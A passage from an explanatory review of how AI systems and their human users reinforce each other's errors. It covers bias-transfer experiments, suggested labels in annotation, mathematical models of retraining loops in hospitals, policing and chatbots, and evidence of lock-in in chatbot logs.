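In a second experiment, the bias came from an algorithm alone. Glickman and Sharot showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots for one second and asked what percentage were moving to the right. Participants did 30 trials alone and 30 with each of three simple algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in random directions. Before seeing the algorithm's answer, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm, so they could not simply copy it.

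Working alone, participants overestimated by an average of 0.6 points. With the biased algorithm, whose bias was 25 points, their average overestimate rose by about two points, to 2.7. With the accurate and noisy algorithms, their bias did not differ detectably from when they worked alone. Another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, for five blocks. Their bias averaged about five points and grew by roughly one point per block.

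The accurate algorithm improved people's judgement, reducing their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Among 50 others who worked only with that algorithm for five blocks, the average error fell by 3.6 points. Participants did not see the correct answers anywhere else, so they could learn only from the algorithms. As Glickman and Sharot say, learning from an algorithm was reasonable if participants believed it was better at the task than they were.

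The biased algorithm made more of the participants' errors go in the same direction, which would matter if their estimates were used as training data. It did not measurably increase the overall size of the errors.

Participants also seem to have missed much of the effect. They rated the biased algorithm as less influential than the accurate one, and about as influential as the noisy one, which had not biased them. Glickman and Sharot argue that the biased and accurate algorithms actually had equal influence. That claim is less secure, because changes in bias and changes in accuracy have no common scale. One of their two methods divides the change in bias by the baseline bias, which was close to zero, so the result is unstable.

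### Generated pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44% of financial managers.

In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 people looked at sets of six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw 100 screens of three AI-generated pictures, each for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. Among 50 people who saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. The changes differed by about seven percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 13. Glickman and Sharot found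 the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

The result makes it more plausible that people learn biases from systems in everyday use, but it covers only the step from AI to people, because nobody trained Stable Diffusion on the participants' choices. The question also has no definite right answer, and participants who had just seen 300 pictures labelled as financial managers may have taken them as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Stock photographs with the same share of white men might have had the same effect, but the experiment had no control group that saw them.

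All three tasks were simple, and participants worked with the systems for a few hundred trials at most. A radiologist's years of training might protect against this kind of learning, as might biopsy results that sometimes show whether a judgement was right. But a radiologist may also use the same system for years. Glickman and Sharot say they do not know how long the effects last.

### After the AI is switched off

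Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep an AI's bias when they go back to working alone. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of them, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half, if it had more light cells than dark ones. The rule was easy, and everyone had to pass a practice test on it.

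A simulated AI then gave advice on 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the first experiment, the 85 students who got this advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for the 84 students who didn't. In the next two experiments, with about 200 people each, the researchers switched the AI off partway through.

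The same researchers repeated the task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Some participants received no warning, so their results can further test the original finding. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong. For comparison, the last column gives their errors on samples with the opposite proportions of dark and light cells, where the AI had been right.

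| Experiment | AI on | AI off | Opposite proportions, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 2% |
| 2023, third, group that had the AI first | 37% | 33% | 1% |
| 2026, first, no warning | 29% | 19% | 3% |
| 2026, second, no warning | 30% | 28% | 4% |

In the 2023 experiments, people who had not yet worked with the AI misclassified only 5% to 7% of the same samples. Participants who had worked with it therefore kept making its particular mistake without its advice, although they had learned the correct rule and applied it well to similar samples. The averages combine people who copied the error often with others who hardly copied it.

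People who had worked with the AI may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from its advice. Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells offer some evidence that they learned a new rule, because the AI had never given advice on such samples and the original rule did not cover them. In the second experiment of 2023, people who had worked with the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%. The first two experiments of 2026 offer less support because they had no unassisted group for comparison.

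Doing the task well alone first did not protect participants from the AI's errors. In the 2023 study's third experiment, half of the participants began without the AI and misclassified 7% of the critical samples. When they then worked with the AI, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as for participants who had started with it.

Participants followed wrong advice even though many knew that the AI made mistakes. In that experiment, 81% said they had noticed some. In the first experiment of 2026, participants who received no warning estimated that 22% of the advice was wrong, when the true figure was 17%. They still followed the AI on the samples where it was wrong every time. Warnings made people follow the bad advice less often, but in the last experiment of 2026, people with both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

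The experiments show that the carry-over lasted at least a few minutes, but not whether it lasts longer, because the unassisted part followed directly in the same session. The second experiment of 2026 took about 14 minutes in all. The carry-over could fade by the next day, or grow much stronger over months of working with a system. Even a short carry-over is a problem for anyone who wants independent labels. If the travel website's engineers hide the model's verdicts for one afternoon to collect fresh labels from their usual moderators, those labels may still contain the model's errors. Moderators who have never used the model would be a safer choice.

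### Suggested labels that become training data

Many organisations now speed up labelling by having a model propose labels for people to check, so it matters how many of the model's errors the checkers remove.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 senior medical students and recent graduates each spent about eight hours marking the medical terms in patients' notes and matching each term to one of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second of two stages, most of them received notes in which software had already marked the common terms and suggested a concept for each. Fifteen percent of these suggestions were wrong.

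Participants corrected most of these mistakes. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong concepts, though one accepted only 8% and another 58%. The difference had little to do with skill, since the person who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average in the first stage. Some of the accepted errors were odd. For example, ten participants let the software label a patient's persistent cough as "persistence", in the sense of mental perseverance.

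If 15% of the proposed labels are wrong and 17% of those survive, about 2.6% of the checked labels still contain the software's mistakes. A model trained on them would inherit far fewer errors than one trained on unchecked output. Five participants also received suggestions that marked words that needed no label, such as "sister". They kept a third of these suggestions on average, a higher share than for the other wrong labels.

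The software's omissions did more damage. Participants with pre-marked notes found a median of 58% of the terms the software left unmarked, compared with 74% for participants who marked everything themselves. Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, so comparing each person's results with their own earlier ones is more reliable. On average, those with suggestions found 12% fewer such terms than in the first stage, while those without found 4% more. Participants did not notice the change, and all said the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find.

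People with suggestions still found slightly more terms overall, so the suggestions would have helped a hospital that only wanted to search its notes. But people with suggestions also missed more of the terms that the software had missed than people without them did. A new model trained on these notes would learn to leave many of those terms unmarked. Levy and colleagues warned of such a feedback loop but did not train a model to test it.

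Labelling tools can also make it easier to accept a wrong label than to fix it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they flagged. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who favoured automation, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. The choice of labellers can therefore affect how many of a model's errors return to it as labels.

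Developers often ask several people to label the same example and treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. This check may fail when the labellers have all seen the same wrong suggestion, because they may agree on the wrong answer. The paper on emissions figures also cites research by Fort and Sagot, who found that errors are more regular when people correct a model's labels than when they label from scratch. Regular errors do not cancel out in training the way random ones do.

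### Retraining on the people who saw the suggestions

A small experiment went further than Glickman and Sharot by retraining a model on labels that people had given with its help. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 students to sort tweets about pandemic measures into four categories, such as support and opposition. Seven students saw no suggestions. Seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. The other seven began with the same model, but in the second round each received suggestions from a personal version, retrained on the expert labels and up to 70 of the student's own. Because the students had seen the first model's suggestions when they gave those labels, any error they had accepted could return in the personal version's suggestions.

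The researchers found no general amplification. Students with personal models accepted 68% of suggestions in the first round and 69% in the second, while those with the fixed model accepted 73% and 72%. Some students accepted fewer suggestions as their model adapted to them, and others accepted more.

This is weak evidence that such loops are harmless. Each retrained model learned from at least 200 expert labels and 70 from a student, so nearly three-quarters of its data came from people the model had never influenced. The researchers also excluded one of the seven students with personal models. This student had accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second on each tweet. The exclusion was sensible in an experiment on careful labelling, but a company with thousands of labellers might not notice such a person, whose labels would put the model's errors back into its training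 data almost unchanged.

Students with suggestions also did better on 60 tweets that experts had labelled. They were right 91% of the time with the fixed model and 83% with the personal ones, compared with 71% without suggestions. But these tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model, and its suggestions for them were almost always right (97% and 94%). On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. Students benefited from good suggestions, as people did with the accurate algorithm in the moving-dots experiment, but the scores are little evidence of how many bad suggestions they would have caught.

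Some recent experiments place people and AI systems in the same network, where each can influence the others. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes two with more favourable results for mixed groups. Shiiku and colleagues found that stories lost variety when only AI systems revised them, whereas groups that included people balanced creativity and variety better. Gaubert and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks. Neither result concerns accuracy, and a group with varied or moderate opinions can still share a mistake. The results do suggest that people can keep something in the cycle that AI systems alone would lose, provided they contribute their own ideas and do not merely approve what they are shown.

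## Mathematical models of repeated cycles

Experiments have tracked errors through one or two cycles, but an organisation may retrain the same system for years. Mathematical models can cover any number of cycles. Their results depend on assumptions about people and systems, so those assumptions deserve as much attention as the results.

### A simple model of the labelling loop

The illustrative calculation below uses the travel website, whose moderators check a model's verdicts. It does not come from a published study.

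Suppose that moderators working alone give the wrong label to a share *h* of reviews. When they can see the model's verdict, they adopt it without examining the review in a share *t* of cases and judge the rest for themselves. If the model is wrong in a share *m* of cases, the share of wrong labels that the website stores is

(1 − *t*) × *h* + *t* × *m*.

Engineers then train a new model on these labels, and training adds a further amount of error, *b*. The new model's error is therefore

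(1 − *t*) × *h* + *t* × *m* + *b*.

The error stops changing when the new model is wrong exactly as often as the old one. Setting the expression equal to *m* and solving gives

*m* = *h* + *b* / (1 − *t*).

The table shows what happens if *h* is 10%, *b* is two percentage points, and the first model learns from labels that people gave without help.

| Share of verdicts adopted unexamined (*t*) | 1st model | 5th model | 10th model | Final level |
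|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 13.9% | 14.0% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 18.2% | 23.0% | 30% |

Raising the share of verdicts that people leave unexamined from 0% to 50% adds only two percentage points to the final error, but raising it from 80% to 90% adds ten. The final error depends on the share of cases that people still examine, and the second increase halves that share, from 20% to 10%. If people examine nothing, the error rises by two points with every retraining until it reaches 100%.

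The term *b*/(1 − *t*) has the same form as the limit that Taori and Hashimoto proved for models retrained partly on their own labels. This makes sense because a label that someone approves without looking is the model's own label.

Most of the damage would not show up in the website's records. When *t* is 0.9, the stored label matches the model's output in at least 90% of cases, because moderators copied it. An engineer who tested the model against those labels would conclude that it was at least 90% accurate, even though its true accuracy had fallen to 70%.

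The model assumes that mistakes follow a pattern that the next AI model can learn, since random mistakes would largely cancel out. It also assumes that moderators choose at random which reviews to skip. If they skip the easy ones and examine the doubtful ones, the loop does less harm.

The model also keeps *h*, *b* and *t* fixed. In practice, moderators might become more careful after seeing the system fail, or less careful after a long run of good verdicts. Even *h* could rise, since Vicente and Matute's participants kept making an AI's mistakes after the researchers had switched the AI off.

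The table applies when engineers train each model only on the newest labels. If they keep every batch, including the original one, the error still approaches the same level, but much more slowly. With *t* at 0.9, the tenth model would be wrong in 15.2% of cases and the hundredth in 18.2%.

Having people judge a sample of reviews without the model does lower the final error. Suppose the website hides the verdict on a random share *s* of reviews and trains on those labels along with the rest. The share of labels copied from the model then falls from *t* to *t* × (1 − *s*). With *t* at 0.9, the first 10% of hidden verdicts helps most, lowering the final error from 30% to 20.5%. Hiding 20% lowers it to 17.1%, and hiding half lowers it to 13.6%. Training only on the reviews with hidden verdicts would bring the error straight down to 12%, unless the sample was so small that *b* increased.

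The sample also lets engineers compare the model's output with labels that the model did not influence. They cannot use it to find the mistakes that moderators make on their own, because that requires ground truth.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by what a system's decision changes.

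| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who is there for the next decision | People with foreign accents give up on a speech assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded information about the person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
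| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid |

The travel website is closest to an outcome loop, because the moderator's decision becomes the label that the next model learns from. However, a genuine review remains genuine whatever the moderator decides, so a second reader could still correct the label. When a decision changes what happens to a patient, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, which makes an error much harder to find and repair.

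A loop can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system for 1,000 users that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its recommendations produced accurate new information about what these users clicked on, and the underestimate almost disappeared. The loop did harm in another version, where users who did not receive the recommendation left and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89.

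### Hospital models that learn from their own false alarms

An outcome loop can make a wrong prediction come true. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts a death and doctors believe it, they may replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The prediction will then appear correct in the hospital's records. The researchers assumed that wrongly predicting survival leaves the records accurate, because a patient who would die despite treatment still dies.

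Researchers simulated repeated cycles of prediction and retraining with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. When the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation changed the record to a death with a probability that represented doctors' trust in the model. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records, repeated the process and tested each version on separate, unaltered records.

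With full trust, the model's *false positive rate*, the share of survivors for whom it predicted death, kept growing. In a test with a simple linear model, the rate started at 20% and rose over 50 updates, while the *AUC*, the most common measure of performance, stayed about the same. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. The altered records raised the risk scores but left the order roughly unchanged. Doctors act on whether a score exceeds a threshold, and more and more survivors scored above it.

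Resetting the threshold after each update did not solve the problem, because the hospital would have to set it using the altered records. Suppose 1,000 patients would survive with normal care and the model predicts death for 200 of them. If doctors always trust the model, all 200 enter the records as deaths, leaving 800 recorded survivors. The hospital then sets the threshold so that the model flags 20% of recorded survivors, or 160 people. Among 1,000 similar patients, the model would now flag 360, equivalent to the original 200 plus these 160. After the next update, it would flag 488, although the hospital would measure a rate of 20% among recorded survivors each time.

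If doctors trusted the model only half the time, the true rate in this example would settle at about 33%. The example assumes that the ranking never changes and that the hospital uses only its newest records. Adam and colleagues used older records too, which slows the process, but also found that the increase was much smaller when doctors trusted the model less.

The AUC sometimes reveals the problem. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, it fell when the researchers retrained the model on altered records. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one retrained every year on altered records, but worse than one retrained every year on accurate records. Hospitals therefore face a dilemma, because never updating a model also forgoes the improvement that accurate new records could bring.

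Doctors might lose trust in a model as its false alarms increase. When the simulation based this trust on the model's false positive rate on its original training data, false alarms increased more slowly for one type of model but not for the random forest. The random forest's threshold had risen so far that false alarms on the old data became rarer, so the simulated doctors trusted it more. Doctors would need to judge a system on current patients, for whom they often cannot know what would have happened with different care.

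Adam and colleagues proposed looking for a sudden increase in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. In one test with 1,000 training patients, the increase became detectable after 60 new patients when the false positive rate was 10%, and after 440 when it was 5%. When the model had learned from only 100 patients, the increase was detectable after 40 new ones, but by then its false positive rate had risen from 5% to 25%. A change in the kind of patients admitted could produce the same signal, so the test is better for prompting an investigation than for reaching a conclusion.

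As a remedy, the researchers tried discarding suspect labels before retraining. The crudest approach, discarding every new case in which the model had predicted death, worked best, and its results came close to those from removing exactly the false labels. Discarding recorded deaths at random, in numbers matching the unexpected increase, worked nearly as well. Discarding the model's least confident predictions did worse than discarding at random.

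Discarding all predicted deaths may not work as well elsewhere. On the same data, it improved the AUC even when there was no feedback loop, so part of the benefit came from something other than removing false labels. It also means that the only new deaths the model learns from are those it failed to predict.

### What makes amplification faster

In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied which engineering choices make the problem worse. They assumed the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a false label, and used data on income and credit risk as well as the hospital records.

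Engineers often choose the threshold that maximises a score combining missed cases and false alarms. On the hospital data, this threshold gave an initial false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% performed slightly worse at first but better, on average, after a few years of updates.

Flexible models deteriorated faster than simple ones when the initial rate was 20%, because they could fit the false labels more closely. At 10%, there was no clear difference. Standard techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely helped considerably.

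Frequent updates made little difference when engineers kept all the old data, but did more damage when they discarded it. However, a hospital that changes its record system may do best to retrain on recent data alone, even though recent data contains the highest share of labels that the model has influenced.

People who catch only some of a model's errors can help more than the number of corrections suggests. One simulation compared a model with a 10% false positive rate and no human correction to a model with a 20% rate and people who corrected a random half of its errors. At the first update, both produced about the same number of false labels, but the model with human correction deteriorated much less. One likely reason is that random corrections leave similar patients with conflicting labels, whereas uncorrected errors teach the next model a consistent rule. If so, even an inattentive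 reviewer is useful, as long as the errors they miss don't all have something in common. The radiologists and labellers in earlier experiments often missed the same kinds of error, so real review may help less than the simulation suggests.

The false labels were hard to find afterwards. The researchers tried three detection methods, including two that measured how each example affected the model's performance. On the income data, all three detected randomly added errors better than chance but were worse at detecting errors that came from the model. On the credit data, none detected the model's errors better than chance. A false label that came from the model is consistent with that model's predictions, and probably with those of similar models too.

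Independent judgements are easier to collect at the time than to reconstruct later. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for their opinion just before and just after they see the prediction, for a random sample of patients. Comparing the two opinions would show how much the model influences clinicians, and engineers could exclude the cases in which its predictions seemed unreliable. This method resembles hiding some verdicts from the website's moderators. However, a clinician's opinion still cannot show what would have happened under different treatment.

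### Models that prevent what they predict

A correct prediction can also make the data misleading. If a model correctly identifies a patient as high-risk and treatment saves that patient, the records will show a warning followed by a good outcome, which looks like a false alarm. Adam and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from error amplification because it starts with a correct prediction.

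*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a risk score for emergency hospital admission. Suppose the score shows that a drug increases the risk, so doctors take patients off it. A new model compares the patients' original prescriptions with what happened later. Many patients recorded as taking the drug had stopped before it could harm them, so the new model underestimates the danger. If the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, doctors may start leaving patients on the drug.

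Each new score depends on the one before it, because a higher score leads doctors to do more to reduce the risk, which lowers the next score. Liley and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the scores either settle or end up alternating between two values. They settle if the actual risk responds only mildly to changes in the score. The proof assumes that each new model estimates risk perfectly from the latest data, so poor statistics do not cause these problems.

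In one hypothetical hospital, a patient's risk without treatment is 40%, and treatment removes a share of that risk equal to the patient's risk score. An initial score of 40% therefore reduces the actual risk to 24%, which becomes the next score. The lower score leads to less treatment, so the risk rises to 30.4%. It falls to 27.8% in the next round, and the score eventually settles at about 28.6%. This final score accurately predicts the risk after the treatment it prompts, but it no longer shows that the patient would face a 40% risk if doctors did nothing.

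The other hospital gives a treatment that cuts the risk to 10%, but only to patients whose score is above 20%. The first model gives a score of 40%, so the patients are treated. The next model is trained on their outcomes and gives similar patients a score of 10%. Doctors therefore stop treating them, and the risk returns to 40%. The cycle repeats, and every second generation of patients goes untreated because treatment lowered the risk recorded in the generation before.

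This is a *negative feedback loop*, in which a high score leads to a lower one. Pagan and colleagues point out that negative feedback does not guarantee stability, as in the second hospital. Liley and colleagues show that even when scores settle, the value they settle on does not generally make the best use of limited resources for preventing bad outcomes. They also construct a case in which a better method of fitting the model gives worse performance once doctors act on the score, which could lead a hospital to reject the better method.

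In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues used critical-care admissions from two American hospital systems to simulate models influencing the care that later models learn from. A model that predicted deaths became worse at recognising survivors after it was retrained once.

One remedy is to leave a random group of patients unscored and train the next model on their outcomes. This gives an unbiased estimate of the original risk, but those patients lose any benefit the score would have given them. Liley and colleagues therefore say the ethics of such a group need careful thought. For the travel website, an independent sample requires only some extra reading.

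Hospitals could instead model the effects of treatment explicitly, which requires recording what doctors did and how patients changed before the outcome. Another option, from a part of the paper that was not peer reviewed, is to add each new score to the old ones rather than replace them. In the hypothetical second hospital, doctors would keep treating patients because of the original score of 40%, and use the new score of 10% only to decide whether those patients needed more treatment. This approach worked well in some of the researchers' simulations, but in others the scores became chaotic.

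### Police patrols and selective records

A system can also distort its data by determining which cases are recorded, even if it changes no labels. Ensign and colleagues modelled this for police patrols in 2018 and, according to Adam and colleagues, showed that if a city sends patrols in proportion to the crimes that earlier patrols discovered, the area with even slightly more crime eventually receives all the patrols. Pagan and colleagues class predictive policing as a loop through the training data, because the system records crime only where police patrol.

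The researchers used a *Pólya urn*, a standard model of self-reinforcing growth. The urn contains one ball for each crime discovered in area A or area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the area it represents and put it back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball for that area. An area with more balls gets more patrols, so the police discover more crimes there and add more balls.

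Suppose each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, and a patrol discovers a crime on 20% of days in A and 10% of days in B. Patrols in proportion to actual crime would spend two-thirds of their time in A. But A gains records faster because it has more crime and receives more patrols. On average, by the time B has about 900 records, A has about 8,100 and receives 90% of patrols, a share that continues to rise towards 100%.

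It can take a very long time for one area to receive every patrol. If the discovery rates are 11% and 10%, A receives only about two-thirds of patrols by the time the two areas have about 300,000 records between them. A city would change its system, or its crime would change, long before then. Over realistic periods, old records may matter more than small differences in crime. If both areas have the same crime rate but A starts with twice as many records, A will on average keep receiving two-thirds of the patrols, and the new data will seem to justify this.

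The urn model suggests a simple correction, which is to divide each discovered crime by the probability that the city would patrol that area on that day. An area then no longer gains records merely because police go there often. With discovery rates of 11% and 10%, A's share of the adjusted records approaches 52%, in line with its actual share of crime. This works only if every area has some chance of a patrol, because a place that nobody patrols produces no records to adjust. It also cannot correct for officers who treat the same behaviour differently in different areas.

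### How a shared belief could lock in

The models described so far concern one system and the data it produces. A chatbot talks to many people and learns from them, so it could pass a mistaken belief from one person to another. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of how mutual influence between people and AI could lead to *lock-in*, the lasting entrenchment of a belief in a population.

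In one model, a group of *N* participants tries to estimate an unknown number. At every step, people take new measurements, which are right on average but contain random error. Each person has a private estimate, based only on their own measurements, and a combined belief that also takes account of others' beliefs, giving more weight to those held with more confidence.

A *trust matrix* records how much weight each participant gives to every other participant's stated confidence. A value of 1 means that they treat it like their own, 0.1 means that they count only a tenth of it, and 0 means that they ignore it. With one AI and three people, the matrix looks like this:

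| | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's trust in | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person 1's trust in | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2's trust in | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3's trust in | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI learns from everyone and everyone learns from the AI, but the people do not talk to each other. Each person treats the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already includes their own, so they count their own measurements twice. This is the correlation neglect described earlier. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it back to them, they count the same measurements again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

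The long-run effect of the double counting depends on how much confidence returns to a person after one trip through the AI. Suppose there are 101 participants, so *N* − 1 is 100, and both kinds of trust are 0.2. If each person's confidence rises by the equivalent of one measurement, the AI's rises by 100 × 0.2 = 20, and each person's then rises by a further 20 × 0.2 = 4. The next trip adds another 16, although nobody has measured anything new. If both kinds of trust are 0.05, the first trip adds only 0.25 to each person's confidence, and the effect soon dies out.

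The dividing line is

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1.

With 101 participants and equal trust in both directions, each side needs to count just over a tenth of the other's stated confidence to cross this threshold. Above it, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while real measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so new evidence soon has almost no effect and the combined belief stops moving towards the truth. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, beliefs approached the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards it, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a wrong value.

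A person's private estimate is an average of their own measurements, so it approaches the truth whatever the AI does. The printed theorem is therefore wrong that private estimates fail to reach the truth. The proof in the appendix concerns the combined belief, for which the result does hold. People above the threshold would have enough evidence of their own to find the right answer, but would give that evidence almost no weight.

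A locked-in belief can still be close to the truth. In the example with 101 participants and trust of 0.2, if only the 100 people take measurements, the model's equations imply that the final belief's typical error is about 6% of the error of a single measurement. The group has therefore pooled the equivalent of nearly 300 independent measurements by the time it stops learning.

The danger is much greater if the early evidence misleads everyone, as when doctors first learn about a disease from its most severe cases. Later evidence would normally correct the mistake, but a locked-in group would hardly respond to it.

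### How much depends on the assumptions

The result holds only if people and the AI make no allowance for information they have already shared. If both subtracted what they had already told each other, the double counting would disappear, because people in this model have no other way to influence one another. Kong and colleagues' data were inconsistent with people ignoring shared evidence completely, but their participants consulted an AI about separate questions rather than exchanging beliefs with it for months.

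Developers could also break the loop by having the AI learn only from what people thought before consulting it. People might still count some of their own evidence twice, but their extra confidence would not feed back into the AI and grow. Developers would need to collect judgements from people who had not yet asked a chatbot about the topic, which becomes harder as more people use chatbots.

Qiu and colleagues also describe the AI in their example as getting all its evidence from people, although their equations give it measurements of its own. They suggest that abilities an AI acquires independently of people could work against lock-in. In their model, a steady supply of independent measurements would make the final belief more accurate but would not change the threshold, because exponential growth eventually exceeds any steady supply. To prevent lock-in, the AI would also have to give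 less weight to human opinion, or people would have to give less weight to the AI.

The model's weakest point is its assumption that the AI's trust in each person stays the same as the group grows, so that the AI's confidence increases with every user. The paper calls the threshold a "relatively weak condition" because a hundred users need only modest trust to cross it. With a million users, trust of just over a thousandth in each direction would be enough.

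If the AI instead divides a fixed amount of trust among its users, λ₁ becomes 1/(*N* − 1) and the threshold depends only on λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so the condition may not hold automatically for very large groups. Adding up confidence is correct when people's evidence is independent, and averaging is safer when it isn't. Determining whether training a chatbot on millions of conversations is more like adding or averaging would require empirical evidence from outside the model.

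In the model, trust in the AI also does not respond to evidence. Someone whose own measurements kept contradicting the AI would have a reason to trust it less, as students did when Jones and colleagues showed them the correct answers. The appendix extends the result to trust that changes slowly, but only if trust stays high enough to keep the group above the threshold. The model therefore fits better when people rarely find out who was right than when feedback is clear and frequent.

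### A simulation with language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, for each one. Each agent held an opinion on a topic from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline will benefit younger generations. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", which used the same model, and then updated their opinions. The authority's instructions contained opinions from the group, but the agents' instructions described the authority as an expert.

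Another language model rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions that started far apart converged near 0.1 or 0.9. The result held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The simulation shows that a group of language-model agents can converge when they consult an authority that only repeats their own views. It is weaker evidence about people. The same model played every agent, so the agents may have shared a tendency to give in or to favour one side. The instructions also told agents that they were keen to learn, had to state their opinion in fewer than ten words and must take an unambiguous stance. These instructions could easily have pushed opinions towards the ends of the scale even without a feedback loop. A comparison group with the same instructions, but an authority that had no access to the group's views, would have helped to separate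 the effect of the instructions from that of the feedback loop.

The topics were also matters of opinion, so the simulation could show that agents came to agree, but not that they agreed on something false. Because the agents never received new facts, the simulation did not test whether evidence could change their minds once they agreed. The researchers say they would like future simulations to include such evidence. They also searched logs of real chatbot conversations for signs of lock-in.

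## Observation of systems in use

Once a system is in use, researchers can rarely control who works with it or what else changes at the same time. So if they find that something changed after its introduction, they usually cannot rule out other causes.

### Chatbot conversations after an update

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a mirror site over about a year. If people and models reinforce each other's ideas, people's messages should become less varied, and the loss of variety should speed up whenever the site switches to a model version trained on newer human data.

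To measure variety, the researchers used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", and grouped them into a tree of ever broader clusters. They then took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both. With *T* for the number of concepts in the whole tree and *C* for the number in that cluster, the formula is

diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*C*) / log(*T*).

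In a tree of 10,000 concepts, the score is 1 if the concepts in people's messages are so unrelated that no cluster smaller than the whole tree contains any two of them. The score is 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing each pair has 100 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts in the messages are identical.

The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rise may mean that people were discovering new uses for the chatbot.

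The results for updates were more consistent. The trend in variety turned downward at all three version changes that the researchers could examine. The method tests for a change in the slope of the trend, not for an overnight fall, although the paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops". Most of the other measures of variety gave unclear results for one of the two GPT-3.5 updates.

New users with narrower interests could also lower average variety, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users separately. All six measures showed lower variety among these users after updates, but four of the differences could easily be due to chance.

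An update changes many things at once. A new version might decline more political questions or write better code, and people would then use it for different tasks, even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. A shift in users' concepts towards those the model already favoured would be stronger evidence of feedback.

The measure is also very sensitive to repetition. In the tree of 10,000 concepts, if one pair in 100 is identical and the rest are unrelated, the score falls from 1 to about 0.5. A few people who repeatedly ask the same thing could make the whole population look less varied. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that shared their first 75 characters with more than 75 others, but this would not catch repeated questions in different words.

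People may ask about a narrower range of topics without holding a narrower range of beliefs, since two people who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why variety fell. They suggest that companies with their own chatbots could run randomised experiments, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Hospital models and their own records

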